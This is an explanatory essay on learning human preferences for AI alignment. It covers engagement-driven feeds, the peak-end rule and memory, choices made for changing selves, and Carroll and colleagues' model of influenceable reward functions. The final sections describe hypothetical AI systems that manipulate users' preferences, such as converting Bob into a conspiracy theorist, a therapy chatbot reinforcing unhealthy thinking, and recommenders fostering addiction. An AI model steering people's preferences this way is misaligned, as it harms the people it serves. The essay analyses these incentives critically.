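value of visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective decision-maker stays away if the value would be negative. The table shows the implications for W = 1 and v = 1.3.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Value of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 3 |
| Holds reflective interest for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 3.9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.90 | 13 | 0 |
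| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of visits can't tell the second row from the third. If it keeps making its content harder to stop using, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits, which would be hard to explain if long visits meant satisfaction.

Compelling content can be good for people. Suppose v rises by 0.4p because items that are hard to put down are also more enjoyable. The value of a visit then peaks at 4, when p is 0.5 and visits last 11 items. Visits are longest, at about 16.5 items, when their value is zero. Longer visits are therefore a good sign up to a point. In this model, impulse doesn't affect the user's decision to come back, so that decision is better evidence of what she wants than the time she then spends.

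Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make users happy, so their result does not depend on corporate greed. They also assume that the reflective decision-maker's preferences are the user's real ones. Someone who says she wastes her evenings online might accept that assumption, but someone who enjoys an aimless hour there may not.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what people are shown with what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Users rated the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

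The table gives the difference the algorithm made, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet.

| | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

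Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But users in the audit said they barely preferred its selection overall and liked its political tweets less. These users were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet in a survey, whereas people normally scroll past most tweets.

Temptation isn't the only possible explanation. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). It measured how well users' stated values, such as tradition or caring, matched the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 for the kinds of post the algorithm promoted. For the kinds it promoted, the match was worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for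 Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well. Their replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the match was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may be acting consistently with her values, but the algorithm treats her reply as a sign that she wants more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has directly tested whether objections explain the weaker match for replies, and their data on individual users contain only 961 likes, reposts and replies.

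### Keeping only the rankings that choices never contradict

One response to all these contradictions is to use only the part of a person's behaviour that is free of them. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed the following rule:

x ranks above y if, in every situation where both are available, the person never chooses y.

A situation here includes both the menu and the circumstances, such as how a question is worded. The rule doesn't require a theory of how people make mistakes, and its rankings can't run in a circle. For example, if we take the student's prices for the two bets at face value, he would choose the riskier bet over 450 points, 450 points over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the riskier one. Whichever he picks when offered all three, he passes over an option that was supposed to rank above it, so at least one of the three rankings can't hold.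 The same argument rules out any other circle.

The rule's drawback is that it often can't rank two options. Nora takes a film tonight over a concert tomorrow but prefers the concert when she books ahead, so the rule doesn't rank them. It doesn't rank taking an apple against taking nothing for Sen's guest either, although she made no mistake. Random slips leave more options unranked. If someone picks the worse of two options 5% of the time, she has a 40% chance of contradicting herself within ten choices and a 99.4% chance within a hundred, so more data leaves the observer with fewer rankings. But if someone makes the same mistake every time, her choices never contradict each other, and the rule counts the mistake as a preference.

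Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. This would restore many rankings, but it requires the observer to judge which choices were mistakes, a judgment their rule had seemed to avoid. The rule may be most useful to an assistant for deciding when to act alone. The assistant could act on the rankings that no choices contradict and ask the person about the rest.

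### Correcting for known biases

A second response is to decide which answer is the mistake and correct it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation suggests that the prices are wrong, since people adjust too little from the prize, so some economists treat direct choices as the standard and prices as biased. But in the newer data that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed, the direction of the gap between choices and prices depended on the bet. When people compared a sure payment with a bet that had two possible outcomes, they tended to be more cautious in choosing than in pricing, but with three possible outcomes they tended to be more cautious in pricing. A correction learned from two-outcome bets would therefore make inferences about three-outcome bets worse.

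*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests replacing lists of known biases with the assumption that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, an idea called resource rationality. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. An observer who assumes this could work out which errors to expect, and give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer.

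In the betting experiments reported in *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) timed people's decisions. They found that people had taken significantly longer over choices that later conflicted with the prices they put on the bets. People probably take longest when two options seem almost equally good, so a slow decision may be a sign of difficulty rather than reliability.

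For social media, the natural correction is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by picking, from the twenty or so tweets each user had rated, the ten that user most wanted to see. The new selection was happier and less angry than the algorithm's. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Either people prefer this on reflection or their reflective answers are biased, and we can't tell which from the ratings. With a larger pool, users might also have picked civil posts from their opponents.

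The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 to the idea of correcting people in this way. They argued that it assumes each person has a perfectly rational person inside, whose preferences would emerge if the psychology were stripped away. That seems roughly true of Nora at bedtime, since she says much the same thing every morning. It is hard to say what preferences would remain for the student with the bets once he stopped looking at either the prizes or the odds.

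### Giving up preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* takes the third and most radical approach. It argues that preferences aren't basic, because people build them from reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health. It proposes modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then acts. This model can explain why people weigh a prize and its odds differently when asked to price a gamble than when asked to choose between gambles.

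The second stage can fail. The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without finding them equally good. A small bonus for moving probably wouldn't decide the matter, as it would if she found them equal. A reward function assigns each option a number, so it can't represent her preferences.

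The paper concludes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, whatever mix of preferences its user shows at a given moment. This would help in some of the cases above. A good assistant wouldn't run the money trick on the student, even if he willingly accepted each trade, and it might tell him that his answers conflict. It also wouldn't keep refilling the crisps of someone who has asked it not to.

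One reply from defenders of preferences is that much of the argument counts against reward functions but not against preferences. The paper lists ways to represent incomplete preferences, such as scoring each value separately or giving an option a range of scores instead of a single one. A machine could use these and still aim to satisfy whatever preferences the person has.

Russell's definition of a preference also answers part of the charge, because a person's ranking of whole possible lives already reflects her reasons, values and manners. Sen's guest has no conflict in that ranking, because a life in which she takes the last apple differs from one in which she leaves it. This reply is weaker for the emigrant, who might watch both of Russell's films and still be unable to choose.

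The most practical objection is that standards can't replace the inference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. An assistant that aims to be good at its role must therefore still work out what its user wants from what she does and says, and it faces the same difficulties in doing so. The people negotiating its standards will also argue for what they prefer, and some of those preferences may depend on how the question is put. The paper describes its arguments as brief and not meant to be decisive. But its proposal does change what an assistant may do when the inference fails. A machine built to maximise a reward function has to choose a trade-off between the emigrant's freedom and her security, whereas a good adviser could explain what each country offers and let her decide.

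## Living through an experience and remembering it

People's judgements of past experiences often don't match how they felt at the time, so even someone who has had two experiences may misjudge which was better. Because people rely on these judgements when deciding what to repeat, an observer may learn from their choices what they liked remembering instead of what they liked living through.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin formalise this difference in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Jeremy Bentham, an eighteenth-century philosopher, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, whereas modern economists use it for the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Experienced utility, which is closer to Bentham's meaning, is how good or bad something feels while it happens, added up over its duration. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the experience to have been.

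The paper gives the example of a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters. One gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast, but he forgets this by the next morning, so he uses both equally often. An observer who only counted his choices would conclude that he doesn't mind which toaster he uses, but one who saw him gasp and pull his hand away would realise that he does.

### When moments can be added up

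To add up an experience, we need a number u(t) for how it feels at each time t, with 0 meaning neither good nor bad. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin propose that the value of an experience lasting from time 0 to time T is

∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt,

where v converts the person's reports to a scale on which a feeling with twice the value counts twice as much. They prove that this formula ranks experiences correctly if, apart from some technical details, three conditions hold:

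1. Adding a neutral period makes an experience neither better nor worse.
2. Making any moment feel better never makes the whole experience worse.
3. Replacing part of an experience with something better, judged on its own, makes the whole experience better.

The third condition is the most demanding, because it means that the value of an hour can't depend on the hours around it. The condition applies to feelings rather than activities, so a strenuous walk can still be more appealing after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis. If tennis has left someone too tired to enjoy the walk, u(t) will already be lower during the walk.

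The formula also implies that order doesn't matter. An hour of pain followed by an hour of pleasure is worth the same as the reverse, provided each hour feels the same in either order. The formula doesn't discount later feelings either, and it requires the person to use the same scale throughout. The paper concedes that this requirement would probably fail in a comparison between someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

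### The peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, people looking back on an experience judge it by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. They don't seem to add up all the moments. How long the experience lasted makes little or no difference to their judgement, an effect psychologists call duration neglect.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe a study in which people judged how unpleasant an episode had been for somebody else. They saw discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes during something like loud drilling. One episode was rated 2, 5 and 8, and another 2, 5, 8 and 4. If each rating stands for five minutes, total discomfort (rating multiplied by minutes) is 75 for the first episode and 95 for the second, and the average ratings are 5 and 4.75.

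| Ratings | Total discomfort (rating × minutes) | Average rating | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 75 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 95 | 4.75 | 6 |

The longer episode contains all the discomfort of the shorter one plus five more minutes at 4, so its total is higher by 20. But its peak-end average is lower by 2, because it ends with milder discomfort. People judged the longer episode much less unpleasant.

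### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would make the same judgement about their own pain and act on it. They had 32 male students put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which was moderately painful. In a separate trial, the students put the other hand in the water for 90 seconds. The first 60 seconds were the same. Over the last 30, the researchers secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C, which still hurt but usually less. Half the students had the long trial first. The researchers told all the students to expect a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

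Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, though anyone who wanted as little pain as possible would not have. In a replication with 37 people who did not rate their pain during the trials, 24 chose it.

The peak-end rule also helps to explain why some students chose the long trial and others the short one. For 21 students, pain fell clearly at the end of the long trial, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. If 8.5 was also their worst pain, the average of their worst and final pain was 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Seventeen of them chose the long trial. The other 11 students felt little or no relief, so the rule predicts no strong preference, and 5 of them chose the long trial.

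Asked to compare the trials, the students said on average that the long one had caused less discomfort overall, which can't be right if it contained the same 60 seconds and then more pain. So they apparently didn't choose it because they saw some benefit in the extra pain. Most could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, but didn't use this when choosing. One student who did think about it muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

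The form of the question matters here too, as it did for the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin mention unpublished experiments in which people judged descriptions of a long and a short trial. People almost always chose the short trial when they saw both descriptions together, but most followed the peak-end rule when they judged such descriptions one at a time.

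### Memories of a medical procedure

Cold water in a laboratory is a minor discomfort, so researchers also studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. Patients in a Toronto hospital rated their pain every minute and later judged the whole procedure. Procedures lasted 23 minutes on average but varied widely. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that the later judgement had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with duration. Rating the pain every minute might have drawn patients' attention to its worst and last moments, but the result was similar for 53 patients who gave no ratings during the procedure. An observer estimated their pain instead, and the peak-end average of those estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements.

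*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested whether a gentler ending would lead patients to remember a colonoscopy as less unpleasant. The trial randomly assigned 682 patients to the usual procedure or to one with an extra period of up to three minutes at the end, when the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum. This was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what came before. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the extra period and 2.5 without it. Patients who had the extra period later rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9.

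The researchers also hoped that better memories would make patients more willing to come back. Over about five years, 53% of those who had the extra period returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found, and even then the true effect could have been close to zero. Many patients may also have stayed away because they didn't need another examination.

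### How far the rule holds

The peak-end rule is less special than these experiments might suggest. In the randomised trial, a patient's average pain predicted the later rating better than either the worst moment or the last three minutes did. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 results from many kinds of experience. The peak-end measure correlated strongly (0.58) with people's later judgements, and duration had almost no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the judgements about as well as the peak-end measure did.

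These explanations are hard to separate because people with a high average also tend to have high peaks and good endings. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) had enough data to try. They asked 1,889 people how happy they were several times a day for about four weeks, then asked for an overall judgement. The average of these reports explained 46% of the variation in how strongly people agreed with "In general, I feel happy". Adding each person's happiest moment and last moment raised this to 48%. When the researchers instead asked people to estimate their average answer over the four weeks, adding those two moments made no detectable difference.

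The peak-end rule also weakens over time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites research in which the peak and end stopped being good predictors somewhere between three and seven weeks after an experience. After that, people relied more on their general knowledge of that kind of event. In other research it cites, the best predictor of how people judged an ordinary day was their average feeling, weighted by how long each part lasted.

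People may sometimes form an overall judgement of an experience as it happens, rather than work it out later from memory. *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* (Mason, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged the value of a series of sums of money. Most seemed to keep a running average, either alone or in combination with memory, and only a few relied purely on the sums they could recall.

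Replacing the peak-end rule with an average doesn't make memory a good guide to experienced utility, because an average also leaves out duration. In the drilling example, the longer episode has a lower average as well as a lower peak-end average, even though its total is higher. The four-week study can't show whether people take duration into account, because everyone was judging roughly the same length of time.

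### Choices follow memory

Experienced and remembered utility can also differ for a holiday. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, followed 41 students before, during and after a holiday. The students predicted how they would feel, then carried a small computer that prompted them seven times a day to record how they felt. Four weeks after the holiday they said how they remembered it, and about a week later they said whether they would take the same holiday again.

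Students remembered both more enjoyment and more unpleasant feelings from their holiday than they had reported at the time. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people forget the many neutral moments. Students who enjoyed the holiday more while on it were more likely to want to repeat it, but only because they also remembered it more fondly. Once the researchers took memory into account, neither feelings during the holiday nor predictions beforehand helped to explain who wanted to go again.

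This was a small study, and it measured a stated wish instead of an actual booking. The students also reported their memories and their wish within about a week of each other, which may have made the two agree more closely. Still, the result fits the cold-water experiment, in which people expected to go through what they chose.

An observer who ignored the role of memory could draw the strange conclusion from that experiment that an extra 30 seconds in painfully cold water has positive value. Suppose the observer treats the 32 students as alike and applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Since 22 chose the long trial and 10 the short one, the observer would infer that the long trial is worth ln(22/10), or about 0.8, more than the short one. The trials differ only in the long one's last 30 seconds, so the observer would assign those seconds a value of about +0.8.

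An observer who knows about the peak-end rule can avoid this mistake but still has to choose between two explanations. The students may want as little pain as possible but have a planner that wrongly uses memory to compare the trials, or they may want the better memory and have chosen correctly. As with Nora's late nights, both explanations predict the same choices, but a machine arranging the third trial would choose the short one under the first explanation and the long one under the second.

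What people do during an experience can also provide evidence. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that pleasure and pain mainly control what a person does at that moment, whereas memories control what she later seeks out or avoids. All the students took their hands out of the water as soon as they were allowed to, which suggests that they didn't enjoy the last 30 seconds. But people can also stay on impulse, as when they keep scrolling through posts, so Kleinberg and colleagues treated the decision to come back as better evidence. The cold-water experiment shows that decisions to come back are also biased.

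An observer could also ask people how they feel during an experience, as the holiday study did, or measure signs such as facial expressions. This would help to estimate experienced utility, but it wouldn't settle whether a machine should serve experienced utility.

### The case for counting moments

One argument for experienced utility is that a life consists of moments, and remembering takes up only a few of them. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use a series of painful daily injections to illustrate the case for adding up moments. If each injection hurts equally, a patient who has nine instead of seven suffers two injections' worth more, even if they later remember the longer series as no worse.

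Adding up the moments of an experience includes the pleasure of remembering it later. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give the example of a safari in Kenya, whose value includes the later evenings of showing slides and telling stories. Because that pleasure is already part of the total, counting a good memory separately would count it twice.

On this view, whether a better memory is worth some extra pain depends partly on how long the person will spend remembering. The longer drilling episode adds 20 units of discomfort. If its better ending makes each minute spent thinking about it 1 unit less unpleasant, the person would have to think about it for 20 minutes to make up for the extra discomfort. That seems unlikely for a noisy quarter of an hour, but someone could easily spend that long remembering a holiday.

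Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long cold-water trial a mistake. They doubt that any student, after 60 seconds, would have turned down a dry towel to keep his hand in slowly warming water. The students also did not say that they were willing to suffer for a better memory. They seem to have relied on their memories to judge which trial had been less painful.

The same reasoning could apply to public policy. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explore judging policies by how people feel in their daily lives instead of by what they say they prefer. People tend to underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, so their stated preferences may be a poor guide to how a policy would affect them.

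### The case for counting stories and memories

The main objection is that people want more from life than pleasant feelings, such as achieving things, being good parents and having lives that make sense to them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin accept this. They don't endorse Bentham's view that only pleasure and pain matter, and they apply their theory only where someone has already judged that feelings are a relevant standard.

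The Association for Psychological Science reports that 5% of cyclists on a long bicycle trip expected to be disappointed, 61% said during the trip that they were, and only 11% remembered it as disappointing as little as a week later. They may have forgotten the bad parts. It is also possible for a cyclist to remember being wet, exhausted and miserable and still say the ride was worth it, perhaps because she is glad that she finished or that she and her friends got through it together. If so, adding up her feelings during the ride would leave out the reason she went.

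Order may matter as well. Two lives could contain the same moments in opposite orders, so that one steadily improves and the other steadily gets worse. The formula gives them the same value, but many people would prefer the life that improves. A defender of the formula could reply that hope and regret would make the two lives feel different, so they wouldn't contain the same moments. That is probably true of most real lives. But someone who still preferred the improving life after being told that both lives contained the same feelings would be rejecting the formula, and it is hard to say what mistake she would be making.

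Memories can also have useful effects. A patient who knows that she tends to avoid unpleasant examinations might reasonably choose a longer one with a gentler ending, if it made her more likely to return and catch a cancer early. The randomised trial gives only weak evidence that this would work. Her choice would differ from the students' because she would know about the extra discomfort and have a reason to accept it.

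Making this choice on someone's behalf is harder to justify. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that a doctor who prolongs a painful procedure without telling the patient fails to respect the patient's right to decide. Telling the patient might weaken the effect, though nobody has tested this. Kahneman and colleagues thought that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that patients who had been through both versions would generally prefer to repeat the longer one. They doubted that there was a straightforward answer to which preference should count.

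### Comparing whole experiences

A preference, as Russell defines it, doesn't have to favour either the experience or the memory of it. Someone who watched his two films of possible lives could consider both how each life felt and what it meant to her. She might reject the longer cold-water trial, where the extra pain achieves nothing, and still choose the miserable bicycle trip. This fits the finding that people almost always choose the shorter trial when they see both described together.

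But watching a film is itself an experience that people judge afterwards. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short films of subjects such as a coral reef or an amputation, in versions lasting about 45 seconds or two minutes. In one experiment, participants ranked the films by how much each would add to the pleasure or unpleasantness of a longer videotape. The length of a film had no effect on its rank. Someone who watched films of two lives might also overlook how long an illness or a happy period lasted, so she would need to see the length of each part as well as how it felt.

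Sometimes it is possible to help without deciding which kind of utility matters more. Armitage points out that doctors could use pain relief to ease the worst moment instead of adding a gentler ending. Suppose this changed the shorter episode's ratings from 2, 5 and 8 to 2, 5 and 6. The peak-end average would be 6, the same as with the extra five minutes, but total discomfort would be 65 instead of 95.

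## When preferences change, or the AI changes them

Someone shown Russell's two films of possible lives might choose one at twenty and the other at fifty, and neither choice need be a mistake. An assistant that had both answers would still have to decide which to act on. If it had been advising her for those thirty years, its advice might also be part of the reason her answer changed.

### Three explanations for a new habit

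Suppose Nora has lunch at the same cafe every day and chooses between fish and soup. She thinks the fish is fresh, which makes it worth 4 more to her than the soup, but its higher price counts for 2 against it. The fish is therefore ahead by 2, and under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 she orders it on 88% of days. One month this falls to 12%, which means that the fish is now behind by 2. At least three things could have happened:

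- New information: she has heard that the cafe sometimes serves old fish, which would be worth 6 less to her than soup. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that today's is fresh, the fish is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 more than the soup, and the price puts it behind by 2.
- New circumstances: the cafe has raised the price of fish, which now counts for 6 against it, and 4 − 6 = −2.
- A new preference: she has become uneasy about eating animals. Even fresh fish is now worth no more to her than soup, and the price again puts it behind by 2.

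An assistant could find her a cafe with fresher fish if she doubts the freshness, a cheaper one if price is the problem, or a vegetarian one if she no longer wants to eat animals, but her orders don't show which she needs.

The observer can read the price on the menu, but some circumstances are harder to see. Someone who turns down breakfast may have eaten already. To test whether new information changed what Nora orders, the observer could show her that the fish is fresh. If she goes back to ordering it on 88% of days, her preference hasn't changed. If she doesn't, she may have a new preference, or she may not trust the evidence. A person's tastes can also seem to change while she is still finding out what she likes.

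An observer who assumes preferences are fixed will misread any change. Suppose Nora preferred fish to soup until she turned against eating animals, and that 100 lunches from before the change and 100 from after it together contain equal numbers of each. The observer would conclude that she values fish and soup equally, which was never true.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that current methods of learning reward functions mix these explanations together. The inferred reward function can change because someone has learned a fact, lost her temper or eaten breakfast. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count such cases as changes in preference, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two.

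### Which self to serve

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2021) notes that values can change gradually or abruptly, permanently or temporarily, and through outside influence, inner change or no particular cause. An assistant then has more than one set of preferences it could follow. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food.

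The simplest policy is to serve Alice's present preferences and order the food. This respects her right to run her own life, and the assistant doesn't have to weigh what she wants now against what she wanted earlier. But under this policy, people can't use an assistant to hold themselves to a decision, which is what Alice asked for. It also lets her have the burger now and leaves her future self to live with her health problems.

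Parfit (1973) gives an argument for the earlier self in *Later selves and moral principles*. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

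Parfit thinks being the same person over time depends on psychological connections, such as memories and ideals, which can be strong or weak. On this view, the wife could reasonably see the middle-aged man as a later self who cannot release her from a promise she made to the young man.

What the wife should do depends largely on why he changed his mind. If he learned that a corrupt official would end up with the land, his younger self would probably have wanted her to revoke the document too. So she has to tell new information from a new preference, as Nora's observer did. The young man is also easy to side with because he is generous. If he had instead been a harsh landlord who was afraid of going soft, and had made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, a rule that always favoured the earlier self would keep the land from the peasants.

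### Experiences that change the chooser

Sometimes a person's own choice changes her preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that certain experiences, such as having a child, are transformative in two ways. A person can't know what the experience will be like for her until she has it, and having it may change what she values. Asking parents doesn't solve the problem, since they have already changed.

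Suppose Nora is deciding whether to have a child. She now rates a life with a child at 4 and a life without one at 6. If she has a child, she will rate that life at 10 and a childless one at 1. If she doesn't, her ratings will stay the same. She should remain childless if she goes by her present preferences, but either choice is right if she goes by her later ones, because she will prefer whichever life she chose.

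In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew discusses what this means for governments that nudge people, for example by choosing which option they get by default. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would approve of it by their own standards. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that if the nudge leads to a transformative experience, people may approve afterwards only because it has changed their values. In Nora's case, a government would pass the test whether it nudged her towards having a child or away from it.

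Pettigrew's own answer, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), is to treat such a decision as one made for a group of the person's past, present and future selves. He rejects the ideas that people's values never really change and that one set of values is the true one. He scores each outcome by a weighted average of the ratings from the selves who would exist in it. If Nora's present and future selves have equal weight, having a child scores (4 + 10)/2 = 7 and remaining childless scores (6 + 6)/2 = 6. If her present self has more than two thirds of the weight, remaining childless scores higher.

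Pettigrew suggests that a person may also owe something to earlier selves whose sacrifices put her where she is. On this view, someone who spent her twenties training as a doctor but has since lost interest might have a reason to practise for a while.

The average makes sense only if a 10 from Nora the parent means as much as a 10 from Nora today, and her choices alone can't show whether it does. Averaging also favours futures in which she is easy to please. Suppose an assistant could persuade her to be delighted with whatever she had, so that she would rate her later life at 10. Equal weights would favour this future even if her present self rated it only 5, because its average, (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5, is higher than that of either of her other options. Giving less weight to selves created this way would fix the problem, but somebody would first have to decide which changes are acceptable.

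In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes deciding for someone whose preferences change as a philosophical problem. He separates it from the practical problem for engineers, who have to make sure that an AI system has no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, built a mathematical model to study both problems. A situation in the model has two parts. One is the state of the world, s. The other is the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how she judges things, including her beliefs and moods. When the machine takes an action a, both can change, with probability

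P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any moment, even one when the person was in a different cognitive state. A sober man, for instance, can have a view about what he does when drunk. The score for a whole course of events is

Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), with the sum running over every step t from 0 to H − 1.

This has no definite value until somebody decides which θ to use. It could be the person's initial cognitive state (θ₀), her final one (θ_H), or her state at each moment (θ_t).

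An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows how much the decision matters. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will become one only if his AI assistant encourages him, and then he will hate it. Suppose the assistant decides at the start of each of three years whether to encourage him. If it does, he spends that year as a poet. If it doesn't, he gives up poetry and his ambition returns. When he is ambitious, he scores any year as a poet at 10, and when he is a poet, he scores it at −10. He always scores other years at 0.

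| The assistant's plan | Initial preferences | Final preferences | Moment-by-moment preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Encourage him for two years, then stop | 20 | **20** | −20 |
| Encourage him for all three years | **30** | −30 | −30 |

The bold number in each column marks the best possible plan. If the assistant goes by Derek's initial preferences, he spends three years doing something he hates for an ambition he no longer has. If it goes by his final preferences, it stops just in time for the ambition to return, and he looks back with pride on two years he hated. If it goes by his preferences at each moment, he keeps longing to be a poet but never writes any poetry.

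Writing a single reward function that takes Derek's cognitive state as an input would not avoid the choice. Somebody would still have to decide how much reward to assign to a year as a poet, and whether the ambitious Derek has any say in it.

### How far ahead the system looks

In another of the paper's examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally scores each step at 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each step at 100 if the system shows him more and −100 if it doesn't. He returns to normal if the system stops showing them.

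Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives each step at the time. Over two steps, showing him the theories each time gives −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing gives 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. A system that looks at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he starts out strongly against it. A system that uses his final preferences will convert him even if it looks only one step ahead, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100.

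A defender of moment-by-moment scoring might say that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist for life, his score should be far enough below −100 to outweigh all the enjoyment that follows. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could also raise his own scores to make sure he stays converted, and the two Bobs could keep making their scores more extreme forever.

They also apply the same numbers to a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has some energy, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No rule based only on the numbers can do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

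Limiting how far a system looks ahead would protect Bob from moment-by-moment scoring, but it can cause other problems. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait gets clicks at once and loses people's trust only later. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube experimented with systems that look further ahead. But those systems can learn slower ways to influence people, such as getting them addicted.

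### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should maximise. As Bob's case shows, moment-by-moment scoring rewards the system for making people easier to please. Final scoring is worse in this respect, because it gives no weight to what a person thought before the system changed her mind.

Initial scoring removes one reason for a system to change people, since it gains nothing from their later approval, but Derek's assistant still changes him as a side effect of pursuing what he first wanted. Initial scoring can also lock people into their early preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep showing him such theories, and will convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its client's preferences while he still approves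 of his unhealthy habits of thought, and then encourages those habits long after he would have begun to question them.

The other five notions try to avoid these faults:

- Natural shifts: score each moment by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. This leaves room for people to grow, but only as much as they would have grown alone. It also fails Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the assistant pushes him into poetry.
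- Constrained moment-by-moment scoring: score each moment by the person's preferences at the time, but allow only plans under which her preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. This protects both Bob and Derek. But a tutor or a therapist can hardly do any good under such a rule, and in most of the paper's examples it permits nothing except inaction.
- Myopic scoring: consider only the next step. The system then leaves Bob alone but serves clickbait, and it can't carry out any plan whose benefits come later.
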